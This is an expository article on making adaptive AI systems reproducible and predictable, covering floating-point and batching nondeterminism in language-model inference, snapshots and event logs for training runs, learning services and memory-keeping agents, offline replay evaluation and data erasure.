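# Reproducibility and predictability of behaviour in adaptive AI systems

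## What it means to replay or to predict an adaptive system

An adaptive AI system is one whose later behaviour depends on what it has learned, stored or reasoned since it started. Examples include a spam filter that retrains on its users' corrections and a chatbot that keeps notes from one conversation to the next. The behaviour of such a system is reproducible if someone can make the system repeat it, and predictable if the people who run the system or are affected by its decisions can tell in advance what it will do.

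Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant that answers customers' mail, keeps notes on each customer and can issue refunds. Yesterday it refunded an order that the customer had only asked about. The assistant's operator, the person who supervises it and has to anticipate its behaviour, wants to replay the episode step by step and to know whether it will happen again. If she sends the same message this morning and the assistant replies without issuing a refund, she has learned very little, because its notes have changed overnight and its answers depend partly on chance. Even if she could replay yesterday's episode perfectly, she still wouldn't know what the assistant will do with tomorrow's mail.

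### State, input and chance

It helps to write the system down as a function F. At step t, F takes the system's state s, an input x and a random draw u, and returns an output y together with a new state:

(yₜ, sₜ₊₁) = F(sₜ, xₜ, uₜ)

The state is everything inside the system that affects its next output. In a neural network, the main part of the state is the weights, the numbers (often billions) by which the network multiplies its inputs before summing them. Training sets the weights through a long series of steps, each of which adjusts them slightly after a batch of examples. Some systems continue training while in use. In many assistants, the weights stay fixed and only the notes and the conversation grow. In both cases the state changes with each message, so sending the same message again a day later does not repeat the original experiment.

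The assistant's inputs include the customer's message, the data returned by the order database and, if the assistant checks the clock, the time of day.

A language model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding program picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities. A high temperature makes them more even, and a low one favours the most probable token. At zero the program always takes the most probable token, which should remove chance. Above zero the picks come from a pseudo-random generator, a routine that expands a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that only looks random. Anyone who has the generator, the seed and the current position in the sequence can reproduce the same draws, so the position is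 part of the state to save. If the draws happen on a vendor's server that hides its generator, the operator can still record which tokens were chosen.

The refund assistant is also an agent, a program that runs a language model in a loop, carries out the actions the model proposes (such as looking up the order or issuing the refund) and feeds the results back in as the next input. According to Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, an agent interprets a goal and splits it into tasks, calls outside tools, carries state from step to step, and revises its plan as it goes. The agent therefore applies F many times in a single episode, and small differences compound. One changed token in step two may change the database query, and with it the record the model reads in step three. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave agents the same task repeatedly and found that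 60 per cent of the divergence between runs began in the first two steps.

Exact replay requires the starting state, every input, every random draw, and the same F, which in practice means the same software on equivalent hardware. Engineers get the first three from a snapshot (a saved copy of the state at one moment) and an event log (the ordered record of what entered and left the system afterwards). Replay reconstructs a past run from these two records. A rerun starts the task again live, without the recorded answers. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether language-model agents discriminate when they act, anyone who recomputes the published figures from the saved traces gets the same bytes, but a live model on the researchers' own hardware returned different actions when given identical requests at temperature zero.

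Holding F itself constant is the part people underrate. A seed alone doesn't do it: Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from one seed, since each comes with its own generator. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gives a long list of what an operator must record before attempting an exact replay. It includes:

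- the exact version of the model and of the tokenizer, the routine that cuts text into tokens, and the raw bytes of the prompt
- the versions of the serving software, the drivers and the numerical libraries
- the type, number and arrangement of the GPUs, and the number formats in which they calculate
- what the server held in its caches, and which other requests it was processing at the time
- the stopping rules, the temperature and similar settings, and the state of the random generator

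Verma treats these as necessary but does not claim that they are sufficient, since some operation may still vary from run to run. A full list does make it possible to diagnose a replay that fails.

The entry about other people's requests is included because servers process many users' messages together in batches, and the make-up of a batch can influence each answer. Engineers say a server has batch invariance if its result for one request does not depend on the others in the batch. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stochastic CHAOS* that if the whole batch counts as the input, the server may well be deterministic, meaning that it gives the same result each time on the same machine with the same software and the same complete input. A customer who knows only her own message still sees answers change for no visible reason. People who disagree about whether a system is deterministic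 may therefore be disagreeing about what to include in x.

### Rounding, and the order of addition

Why should a neighbour's message make any difference to the arithmetic? Because of the way computers store numbers. A floating-point number consists of a limited count of significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by an AI company, illustrates this with a format of three digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but three digits have room only for 1250, and the remaining 3.4 disappears. Real formats carry more digits and have the same defect. In the usual 64-bit format, with 1e20 standing for a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

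(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Near 1e20, neighbouring representable numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to such a number changes nothing, and the subtraction then leaves zero. On the second line, the two large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 remains. The result therefore depends on how the numbers are grouped and, for a long sum, on the order in which they are added. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero (1, 0.01, 0.00001 and 1e-10, with their negatives), added them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and got 102 different totals, all within 1e-16 of zero.

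Rounding by itself is deterministic. The same company multiplied the same two large tables of numbers on one GPU a thousand times and got identical bits each time. But the result can change when numbers are added in a different order. A neural network's computation consists largely of long sums, and a GPU splits each sum among many processing units and combines the partial results. How it splits them can depend on the hardware, the library version, and how many requests the server is handling together.

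A different order of addition usually doesn't change the output, because the most probable token stays the most probable. Joshi and colleagues give an example of an exception, in which a recipe calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient. The model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Adding in a different order swaps the two figures, so the program at temperature zero picks "butter" instead, and that choice influences every later token. For the refund assistant, the near-tie might have been between a token that begins a refund and one that begins a reply.

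### Three standards of sameness

An operator who manages to rerun an episode still has to decide how similar the two runs must be to count as the same. Verma distinguishes three levels of reproducibility and advises naming the level before the run, because each needs its own test. Joshi and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions under different names.

The strictest standard requires identical bits, which means the same tokens in the same order. Programmers need this when they search for the change that introduced a bug, and investigators need it when they reconstruct an incident. It is also necessary for any process whose later state depends on the exact sequence. A deterministic computation gives the same bits every time on one machine but can give different bits on another model of GPU. Donaghy and colleagues reserve the term "bitwise reproducible" for a computation that also gives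 the same bits on different hardware.

Often only the decision matters, such as whether to grant a refund, and not the wording. Verma recommends this standard for changes to a live service, with a tolerance that the team sets beforehand. One of Verma's experiments shows how much this standard differs from the first. Turning on prefix caching, which saves time by reusing a server's calculations for an opening passage that many prompts share, changed the text of 34 to 47 per cent of answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Average accuracy barely changed, though between 1.1 and 2.0 per cent of the answers went from right to wrong. A team concerned only with average accuracy can accept that, but if each answer decided a customer's refund, some customers would get the wrong decision.

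A replay test must also specify whether it compares an agent's verdicts or the steps that led to them, because an agent can repeat one without the other. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) covers repeated runs on 50 compliance cases. Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, repeated its verdict on 41 of them but its sequence of tool calls on only 22. GPT-OSS, a model from OpenAI, repeated its sequence on 46 and its verdict on 43, and in three cases it took the same steps to different verdicts. Yagubyan found that agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order (an average consistency score of 0.87) but varied more in what they passed to those tools (0.69), and that under 5 per cent of their written outputs matched word for word. An auditor who must show how a decision was reached needs the steps, and a matching verdict is weak evidence that those were the same. Agreement between runs also does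 not show that the decisions are good. Han reports a system whose credit decisions repeated perfectly after it had lost the ability to tell one applicant from another.

The third standard compares how often outcomes occur across many runs, not what happens in any single run. Two versions of the assistant meet it if each outcome occurs about as often in one as in the other. This is the standard needed for research claims and risk estimates. Suppose the assistant issues a wrong refund once in 200 messages of a certain kind. Faithfully replaying one run would not reveal that rate, and live testing would take about 600 independent runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error even once.

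Researchers disagree about which of these standards engineers should aim for. Thinking Machines Lab aims to remove unwanted variation so that identical requests give identical bits. Joshi and colleagues object to making that the default goal. They argue that a language model defines a distribution over answers, so a tester who looks at one canonical answer per prompt will miss the rare and dangerous ones. This is a sound objection to testing with a single run, but a weaker one to making runs repeatable, since the draw u is an input like any other. If F always gives the same result for the same draw, a tester can try a thousand seeds, count the outcomes, and then rerun exactly the one that went wrong. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish the randomness that designers add on purpose from the randomness that the arithmetic introduces unintentionally, and only the second kind undermines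 both standards.

### Replay without prediction, and prediction without replay

It is tempting to think that a system which repeats itself exactly must be predictable. A one-line formula refutes this. The logistic map, which May (1976), in *Simple mathematical models with very complicated dynamics*, used as a model of animal populations, computes each value from the last:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ (1 − xₙ)

Here x is the population as a share of its maximum, between 0 and 1, and r sets how steeply it grows. With r = 4 and a starting value of 0.2, the next values are 0.64, 0.9216, about 0.289 and about 0.822. The rule involves no chance, so anyone who runs the same program from the same starting value gets the same sequence, however long it runs.

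At r = 4, an error in the starting value roughly doubles with each step. An error of one millionth grows 131,072-fold in 17 steps, to about a tenth of the whole range, and the forecast is worthless soon afterwards. Better measurement helps little, because halving the initial error extends the forecast by only one step. May concluded that long-term prediction is impossible in such a regime even when every parameter of the model is known exactly. Rounding errors grow in the same way. In 64-bit arithmetic they begin at around 1e-16 and reach a tenth after about 50 steps. By then, two programs that compute 4x(1 − x) and 4x − 4x², which are algebraically equal, can produce clearly different sequences. Replay is therefore reliable only if every operation in F stays the same.

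Nobody can say where x will be at step 1,000, but the map does allow a forecast, before the first step, of how much time the sequence will spend in each part of its range. May gives the long-run density of the values at r = 4 as proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)). The sequence therefore spends about 20 per cent of its time in the lowest tenth of the range, another 20 per cent in the highest tenth, and only about 6 per cent in the tenth around the middle.

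A fair die is the opposite case. No one can predict the next throw, and throwing again does not reproduce the last one. But the frequencies are predictable. In 6,000 throws, about 1,000 will be sixes, and the count will seldom be off by more than 60. A written record of the throws reproduces the sequence exactly, much as an event log does for an agent whose vendor hides the random number generator, but it doesn't help anyone predict the next throw.

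With a snapshot, a log and an unchanged F, the operator of the refund assistant can replay yesterday's wrong refund as often as she likes without knowing what the assistant will do with a new message. If she has instead kept no logs but has counted wrong refunds for a year, she can estimate quite accurately how many to expect this month, but she cannot show how yesterday's came about. Replay can also help with prediction. From a snapshot taken just before the refund, she can run many continuations with fresh draws, a procedure known as resampling, and count how often a refund follows. This gives her a forecast, at least for situations very like that one.

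Accurate prediction also depends on the forecaster. An operator may predict a system badly even when it is regular enough to be predictable in principle. Simulatability is how accurately an observer can predict a system's outputs on inputs she has not seen it process, and researchers measure it by experiment.

### Why people ask for both

The demand for replay comes mostly from people who must account for a past decision. Han gives an example from an experiment on credit data, in which a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor who has only the refreshed model can't reproduce the original denial, and explanations drawn from the refreshed model don't explain the old model's decision. Even perfect predictions of the current model wouldn't help. The auditor needs the old state and the old inputs, and can't account for the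 denial if nobody kept them.

Prediction matters to people who must decide something now, such as an operator choosing whether to leave the assistant running overnight or a customer wondering whether to bother writing. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that AI systems that take over social functions should be predictable to those they govern. They compare such systems with courts, where judges follow precedent when they can, under the principle of *stare decisis*. An engineer may find this baffling, since it binds the future to the past while methods keep improving, but people sign contracts because they know how a court will read them. On this view, a legal system need not find the best outcome in every case, provided that it gives citizens a stable environment in which to plan their lives.

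Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask that AI systems be predictable "to those they govern". A bank that can replay every decision in its own data centre has not yet given a loan applicant this predictability, because she has no snapshot or event log. Precedent also calls for like decisions in like cases, which is the second standard of sameness and does not require bitwise identity. But when a shop adapts its assistant to do better next month, holding it to last month's decisions prevents some of that improvement. Predictability can also help attackers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask in the same chapter that AI systems withstand people who search them for exploitable flaws, and Joshi and colleagues note that a deterministic system lets an attacker repeat an exploit reliably once he has found it.

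Bostrom and Yudkowsky also saw a harder difficulty, which comes with ability itself. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its individual moves. If they could have, it would have played no better than they did. But they could predict, with good reason, that its moves would tend towards winning positions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect the same pattern in a more general system, where nobody could predict particular actions even if the designers had done everything right. That kind of forecast is enough for a chess team, but the loan applicant wants to know about the one decision that concerns her.

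## Deciding what state and inputs to save

An auditor can reconstruct the loan applicant's denial only from what someone chose to save months earlier. Saving everything is usually too expensive, and an engineer who leaves out one item may not notice until a replay gives the wrong answer. What to save depends on how the system changes. A model in training changes through its optimiser, the routine that adjusts the weights based on the errors on each batch of examples. A service that learns from its users changes with their feedback, and an agent with a lasting memory changes mainly through what it stores there.

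| System | In the snapshot | In the event log |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | weights, optimiser values, step number, random-generator state, position in the data | training examples in the order of use, changes to settings |
| Service that learns from its users | the same, plus feedback that the service has received but not yet applied | requests, choices and their probabilities, feedback, order of updates |
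| Agent with lasting memory | memory store, standing prompts, tool definitions, permissions, open tasks, model version | messages, finished prompts, answers from the model and the tools, times |

All three also need Verma's list of software and hardware versions.

### A model in training

The weights are usually the smaller part of the state to save. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, also keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients (a gradient measures how the error changes as the weight changes) and one of their squares. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the 16-bit copy used in most calculations, 4 for a more precise 32-bit copy, and 4 for each average. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a restart needs the optimiser's part of the state. The same paper describes a snapshot as many kinds of object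 spread over many files, which makes it easy to miss one.

A learner with a single weight shows what a missing item does. Its optimiser is simpler than Adam and keeps only a momentum m, a fading sum of past gradients. After each gradient g it updates m and then the weight w:

m ← 0.9 m + g

w ← w − 0.1 m

Suppose that the weight w is 1.0, the momentum m is 0.5 and the next gradient is 2. The momentum becomes 2.45 and the weight 0.755. If the snapshot lacks the momentum, the restored program starts it at zero, so the momentum becomes 2 and the weight 0.8. If the program grants a refund whenever the weight exceeds 0.78, the restored copy would grant one that the original refused. Comparing the weights at the moment of restoring would not have revealed the fault, because both were 1.0. If both copies went on receiving identical gradients, the gap between their weights would grow from 0.045 towards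 0.45, because the missing momentum would have continued to change the weight for many steps.

With Adam the damage can be more abrupt. *LLMTailor* (2026) warns of large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes without the averages. A spike can arise if a program restores the step number but not the averages. Adam corrects for averages that start at zero, but the correction fades as the step number rises, so the resumed run gets almost none of it. Under Adam's usual default settings, averages that restart from zero are 0.1g and 0.001g² after one step, where g is the weight's gradient. Adam divides the first by the square root of the second, so every weight moves by about 3.2 times the step size, however small its gradient was.

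*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) points out that the trained state also depends on the order of the data. A record of the run's position in the data can still be small. Donaghy and colleagues save how many documents the run has taken from each source, how many passes it has made, the state of the generator that picks the next source, and any text left over from the last training example.

### Frequent snapshots or a long log

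At 14 bytes per weight, one snapshot of a model with 8 billion weights takes 112 GB. A log of a billion training tokens, at 4 bytes each, takes only 4 GB, but recovering the model's state at the end of the log requires repeating the training. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or 4.8 × 10¹⁹ for the whole log. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second needs about 33 hours for this, whereas loading a snapshot at 2 GB a second takes about a minute.

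For a run of 100 billion tokens, saving a snapshot every billion tokens takes 11.2 TB, and reaching any point in the run takes at most 33 GPU-hours of replay. Saving one every 100 million tokens reduces the maximum replay to about three GPU-hours but increases storage to 112 TB. The token log takes 400 GB either way. A single rounding difference spoils a replay from that point on, so frequent snapshots also help by letting the replay resume correctly sooner.

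Engineers can also save only what has changed since the last full snapshot. Han and colleagues note that a full snapshot restores the state directly, while restoring from a chain of changes takes time proportional to the chain's length, usually tens to hundreds of changes. To save more space, some systems keep only the largest changes or round the changes to 8-bit integers. The rebuilt state then matches the original exactly only if training also applied those reduced changes. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves only some of the model's layers at a time, which reduced total storage about 17-fold on average compared with an earlier method that saves changes. For exact replay, an engineer would also need a way to bring all the layers to the same training step.

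Most of this work aims at recovery from crashes. During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta's language model, 419 of 466 interruptions were unexpected failures, according to Han and colleagues. Their system deletes the copies it keeps in fast memory once a full snapshot is safe in remote storage. This suits crash recovery, which restores the newest good state, but an auditor needs the state from a particular day. A team that uses its crash-recovery system as an archive therefore needs to change its deletion rules.

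### A service that learns from its users

The log needs to record the order in which the service applied feedback, because that order can affect the resulting state. For example, if a service moves a score halfway towards each new rating, a score of 0 becomes 0.25 after a rating of 1 followed by a rating of 0, but 0.5 if the ratings are reversed. The order in which the service applied feedback can differ from the order in which users acted, since a complaint may arrive days after the purchase.

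If the log also records the probability of each choice, the operator can use it to estimate how well a different rule would have done, even though users responded only to what the service chose. Suppose the shop's assistant answers complaints with either an apology or a voucher, and the operator wonders how many customers would be satisfied if it always apologised. She has 1,000 logged complaints, half from regular customers and half from new ones. The assistant apologised to regulars with probability 0.8 and to newcomers with probability 0.2. It apologised to 400 regulars, of whom 360 were satisfied, and to 100 newcomers, of whom 40 were satisfied.

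The plain average over all apologies is 400 out of 500, or 80 per cent. This is too high, because the assistant apologised mostly to the customers who are easier to satisfy. The inverse-propensity estimate corrects for that by dividing each result by the probability of the choice that produced it:

V = (1/n) Σ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) rᵢ / pᵢ

Here n is the number of logged events. For event i, xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ the logged choice, rᵢ the feedback and pᵢ the logged probability of that choice. The probability that the new rule would have made the same choice is π(aᵢ | xᵢ). For the rule "always apologise", π is 1 for apologies and 0 for vouchers, so V = (360/0.8 + 40/0.2)/1,000 = 0.65. This estimate is correct if apologies satisfy 90 per cent of regulars and 40 per cent of newcomers.

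The service should log the probability of each option when it makes a choice, because these probabilities change with every update and recomputing them later requires the exact state at that moment. A service that always picks its top-ranked option gives the alternatives zero probability, so its logs contain no evidence for estimating how they would have performed. Very small probabilities make the estimate noisy, because a choice made with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 100. The operator therefore has to let the service choose at random occasionally and accept that some customers will get a worse answer.

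The formula suits a fixed rule. A candidate that learns is harder to judge, because its tenth choice depends on the feedback from the first nine. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, studied a method for this case at Yahoo, first sketched in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010). It starts from the log of a service that chose among K options entirely at random. The candidate goes through the log one event at a time. When its choice matches the logged one, it receives the feedback and learns from it. Otherwise the evaluator discards the event and leaves the candidate's state unchanged. Here is a candidate that starts with apologies and switches after every failure:

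| Event | Logged choice | Customer satisfied | Candidate's choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apology | yes | apology | kept |
| 2 | voucher | no | apology | discarded |
| 3 | apology | no | apology | kept, candidate switches |
| 4 | apology | yes | voucher | discarded |
| 5 | voucher | yes | voucher | kept |
| 6 | apology | no | voucher | discarded |

The estimate is that two out of three customers would be satisfied. Li and colleagues call this a replay method, but it does not reconstruct a past run, because the candidate never served these customers.

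Because the logged choices were random, each event is kept with probability 1/K, whatever the candidate does. Li and colleagues prove that the kept events then have the same distribution as those the candidate would have received in live use, provided that visits are independent draws from an unchanging population. The average over a chosen number of kept events is therefore unbiased. Getting T usable events requires about K × T logged ones.

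Yahoo's log held about 40 million events from ten days in November 2009, with about 20 articles to choose from at any moment. The estimated click rates were close to the live ones for single articles and whole days. Tests of learning systems were harder to interpret because editors' rules sometimes forced an article onto the page, and the log didn't record when. Li and colleagues therefore compared the ratio of estimated to live clicks across systems. The ratio was nearly the same for two simple learners (a regression slope of 1.019 over 16 days) and differed more for a personalised one (1.113 over 18 days). Rankings of systems from such a log are therefore more reliable than the absolute click rates.

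The method estimates an average over many users, so it cannot be used to infer what one customer would have done. It is also less reliable when choices affect later behaviour. People probably click less on an article they see repeatedly, so Li and colleagues had to count consecutive views as one. They also show that a single pass over the log can be misleading, using the example of a learner that flips a coin once to choose a good or a bad option and then keeps it permanently. Its expected score is 0.5, but every pass gives either 0 or 1, however long the log is. For the refund assistant, the method could compare rules for granting, refusing or asking for details, but not the wording of replies, because two free-text replies almost never match.

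### An agent with a lasting memory

Even if the refund assistant's weights never change, a full snapshot needs more than a copy of its notes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between tasks, adds permissions, credentials, open tasks, promises to users and the conditions that activate the agent. Any of these can determine what the agent does. A stored preference can fill in a tool's default settings, and a saved credential may keep working after its owner meant it to expire.

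Springdrift (Brady, 2026) is a program that keeps one agent running for weeks. It only adds records to its ten stores, and it reconstructs its current state by replaying those records in order. Every five minutes it commits the whole directory of memory, settings and logs to git, a version-control system, so the operator can restore an earlier state by checking out an earlier commit. In 23 days with one operator, it produced 41.3 MB of records, so storage is a much smaller concern here than in training.

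Brady writes that a checkout allows exact reconstruction of any past session. That is plausible for the contents of the directory, but they do not include the seven models the deployment used. Connecting the restored memory to a live model gives a rerun, while a replay also requires the recorded answers of the model and the tools. The date also affects the result, because Springdrift halves its confidence in a stored fact every 30 days and calculates the current value whenever it reads the fact. If an auditor restored the same files 90 days after an incident and let the program read today's date, a fact that had confidence 0.8 on the day of the incident would have 0.1. The log should also include the finished prompt, because Springdrift cuts less important memories to fit the rest into a limited space, so the stores alone do not show directly what the model read.

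Restoring an agent's files can't take back a refund or an e-mail it has already sent. The restored agent may have no record of sending it and may send it again. Ding and colleagues discuss work on this failure, in which the agent words its request slightly differently after a restore and the outside service treats it as new. The remedy is to record irreversible actions and their results, then reuse those results instead of repeating the actions.

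Research on such agents has concentrated on storing and retrieving state. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 deal with retrieving stored state and 200 with writing it, while 88 deal with auditing it, 66 with forgetting and 27 with rollback, which undoes changes caused by a bad record. They found none that reported how often recovery from corrupted state succeeds or what resources it requires. The sample is not exhaustive, but the searches deliberately favoured the neglected topics, so the search method is less likely to explain the imbalance.

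Audit and rollback most often lack a link from each action to the records that justified it. Without these links, an auditor can read the assistant's current notes but has to guess which of them led to the refund. The links also give an operator who discovers a false note a finite list of decisions to check. In a pilot test, Ding and colleagues put memory systems through nine kinds of trouble, such as a revoked permission or a deletion request, and scored them on 15 duties. Three systems that stored the plain text of events met 7 duties each, however they searched it. They had no field for the permission currently in force or for a reversed action. A reference program written to follow the rules met all 15. The pilot was small, and the researchers did not try adding the missing fields to the other systems, which might close much of the gap.

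### Records that users want erased

A log good enough for replay also contains customers' messages, addresses and complaints. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies, notes that European data-protection law gives people a right to have such data deleted. Springdrift's housekeeping never deletes its files on disk, and git keeps earlier versions even of files that someone later deletes. Ding and colleagues see a direct conflict between deletion requests and a ledger that forbids destructive changes, because deleting the data would break the ledger's rule.

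After the original message is deleted, its content may survive in summaries, search indexes, cached prompts and procedures the agent has learned. A record of each item's sources helps auditors and also lets a program find these copies for deletion. If the agent merges a hundred messages into one paragraph without noting its sources, the program can't trace that paragraph back to the messages.

If the data has gone into a model's weights, the straightforward remedy is to retrain without it, which *SoK* calls impractical for language models because training can take months. Approximate methods need less computation but remove the data's influence less completely. *Unlearning at Scale* deletes data by replaying the training. Its program returns to an earlier snapshot and repeats the training from there, replacing each deleted example with a dummy text of zero weight so that everything else keeps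 its position and its random draws. As a check, a replay without deletions exactly reproduced all 162,322,944 numbers in a small model, Pythia 160M, and its optimiser state. The method works only if the engineers recorded the original run with replay in mind. If the customer's data entered early, they must repeat most of the run, and the snapshots taken after that point still carry the data's influence.

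Erasing data usually also makes it impossible to replay the episodes that depended on it. An operator can limit the loss by encrypting each customer's records under a separate key and destroying that key on request. This makes every backup of those records unreadable at once but doesn't change summaries or weights. The operator also has to set a retention period for logs that is long enough to cover disputes and any legal requirement. She can replace an erased record with a marker that gives the date and the kind of record removed. If the wrong refund is audited a year later, the auditor still can't reconstruct it, but she can tell whether the record was deleted at the customer's request or lost.

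## Making a model give the same answer twice

A complete snapshot and log do not guarantee that a language model will repeat its answer. The shop's operator can restore yesterday's notes, send yesterday's message at temperature zero with the same seed, and still get a different reply, because the server is handling different traffic today.

A server processes waiting requests together as one batch, so the batch is larger when the server is busy. On the GPU, each operation runs through a kernel, a small program for one kind of calculation, and the fastest way to divide the work among the GPU's cores depends on the batch size. Suppose one of the network's sums is 1230 + 4 + 4 + 4 and the machine keeps three significant digits. When the server is busy, there are enough sums to give every core a whole one. The core adds from left to right, each 4 is lost in rounding, and the total is 1230. When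 the server is quiet, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits the sum between two of them. One adds 1230 + 4, which rounds to 1230, and the other adds 4 + 4 to get 8. The combined total is 1238, which rounds to 1240.

Such differences affect the logits, the raw scores from which the program computes the tokens' probabilities. Temperature zero fixes only the rule for choosing a token from the logits, so the choice in a near-tie, such as the one between "eggs" and "butter", can still change. Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same token either. Suppose the program picks "eggs" whenever its random draw is below the probability of "eggs", and the seed produces a draw of 0.4995. The program picks "eggs" if that probability is 0.500, but another token if it is 0.499.

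Fixing the seed can also fail to reproduce an answer because requests in a batch affect each other's random numbers. SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, addresses this by computing each request's random numbers from that request's own seed (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-42*). Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, found that SGLang's seeded answers still changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch chose its tokens by a different method.

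### A thousand identical requests

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens per answer. The lab got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which gave the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and later near-ties between possible next tokens divided them further. When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

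Many engineers attribute this variation to concurrency. On their account, the GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add their partial results in an unpredictable order. That does happen with an instruction called an atomic add, which adds each core's contribution as it arrives. But the forward pass, the computation that leads from the input tokens to the logits, normally contains no atomic adds, so the same batch gives the same bits however the cores are scheduled. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row of numbers by a large table, first alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669, and running the script again gives the same discrepancy. (The gap looks so big because the example adds products as large as a million.)

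*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) still lists thread scheduling, the older explanation, among the causes. It matters which explanation is right because an operator can control how the software treats a batch but not when a core finishes. Replacing the GPUs with ordinary processors wouldn't help, since kernels on those processors can depend on the batch too.

### Batch-invariant kernels

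Operations that treat each number separately, such as multiplying by a constant, are usually reproducible. The variation comes from operations that add numbers, which in a language model are normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote all three so that the order of addition for one request never depends on the batch.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the average of their squares. Processing each token's list on a single core, whatever the batch size, is enough to keep the result the same. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but small batches run quickly anyway.

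For matrix multiplication, a kernel divides the table of results into rectangular tiles, and one core computes every sum in a tile. When the batch is small, standard libraries either split each sum among several cores or switch to a hardware instruction for smaller tiles, which adds in a different order. The batch-invariant version uses one configuration for every batch size, which made it about 20 per cent slower than NVIDIA's library.

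Attention is harder because the grouping of its sums can depend on how many tokens are cached. To produce the next token, the model computes a weighted sum over all the earlier tokens in the conversation, and the server caches data about those tokens to avoid recomputing it. Suppose a kernel sums in blocks of 32 and handles cached and new tokens separately. If 80 tokens are cached and 48 are new, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. With an empty cache, the same 128 tokens fill four blocks. Writing the new tokens' data into the cache before summing fixes this, because the kernel can then sum over all the tokens in a single layout.

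The other difficulty with attention is splitting the sum. In a long conversation, even one new token requires a long sum, which the kernel has to divide among cores. It normally chooses the number of pieces that keeps all the cores busy, so a sum over 1,000 tokens becomes four pieces of 250 at one load and two of 500 at another. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number, so it always splits this sum into pieces of 256, 256, 256 and 232.

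### Why long answers diverge

If each token has a probability p of flipping between two runs, the chance that L tokens all match is

(1 − p)ᴸ

With a flip chance of 1 in 10,000 per token, two runs match 99 per cent of the time for a reply of 100 tokens and about 90 per cent for one of 1,000. A reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, can easily produce 10,000 tokens, and its runs then match only about 37 per cent of the time. After the first flip, the two runs are continuing different texts. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests alone and then under load. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, but after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

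Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how common near-ties are by comparing the two highest logits at 2.6 million positions. The gap was below 0.1 in about 1 per cent of cases, which means that the leading token was at most 11 per cent more probable than the runner-up. It was below 0.001 in about 1 case in 10,000. Most models calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three decimal digits, and moving to another type of GPU in that format changed the gap by a median of 0.063. A token flips when the change favours the runner-up and exceeds the gap. The researchers used these two measurements to predict how often whole answers would diverge, and their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rate. The number of near-ties shrinks in proportion to the gap, so ten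 times the precision gives a tenth of the flips, but no level of precision eliminates them.

A small change in a logit has the most effect when the token's probability is near 0.5. If a token has probability p, a change of d in its logit moves that probability by about p(1 − p)d. For d = 0.06, a token at 0.5 moves by 1.5 percentage points and a token at 0.99 by only 0.06 percentage points. In sets of 50 runs on four types of GPU, Fu and colleagues found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied. The variation grew with batch size but was similar for all the models. A model will therefore give the same answer twice more often if most of its tokens have probabilities near 1 and its answers are short.

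In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, at temperature zero. Changing only the batch size and the number and type of GPUs made its accuracy vary by up to 9 per cent and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens. Cooper and colleagues trace the accuracy figure to AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points.

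Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B an easier and much larger set of 1,319 grade-school problems at three levels of load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but overall accuracy hardly changed, staying between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent. If two models differ by a few points on a short, hard benchmark, the difference may come from the hardware.

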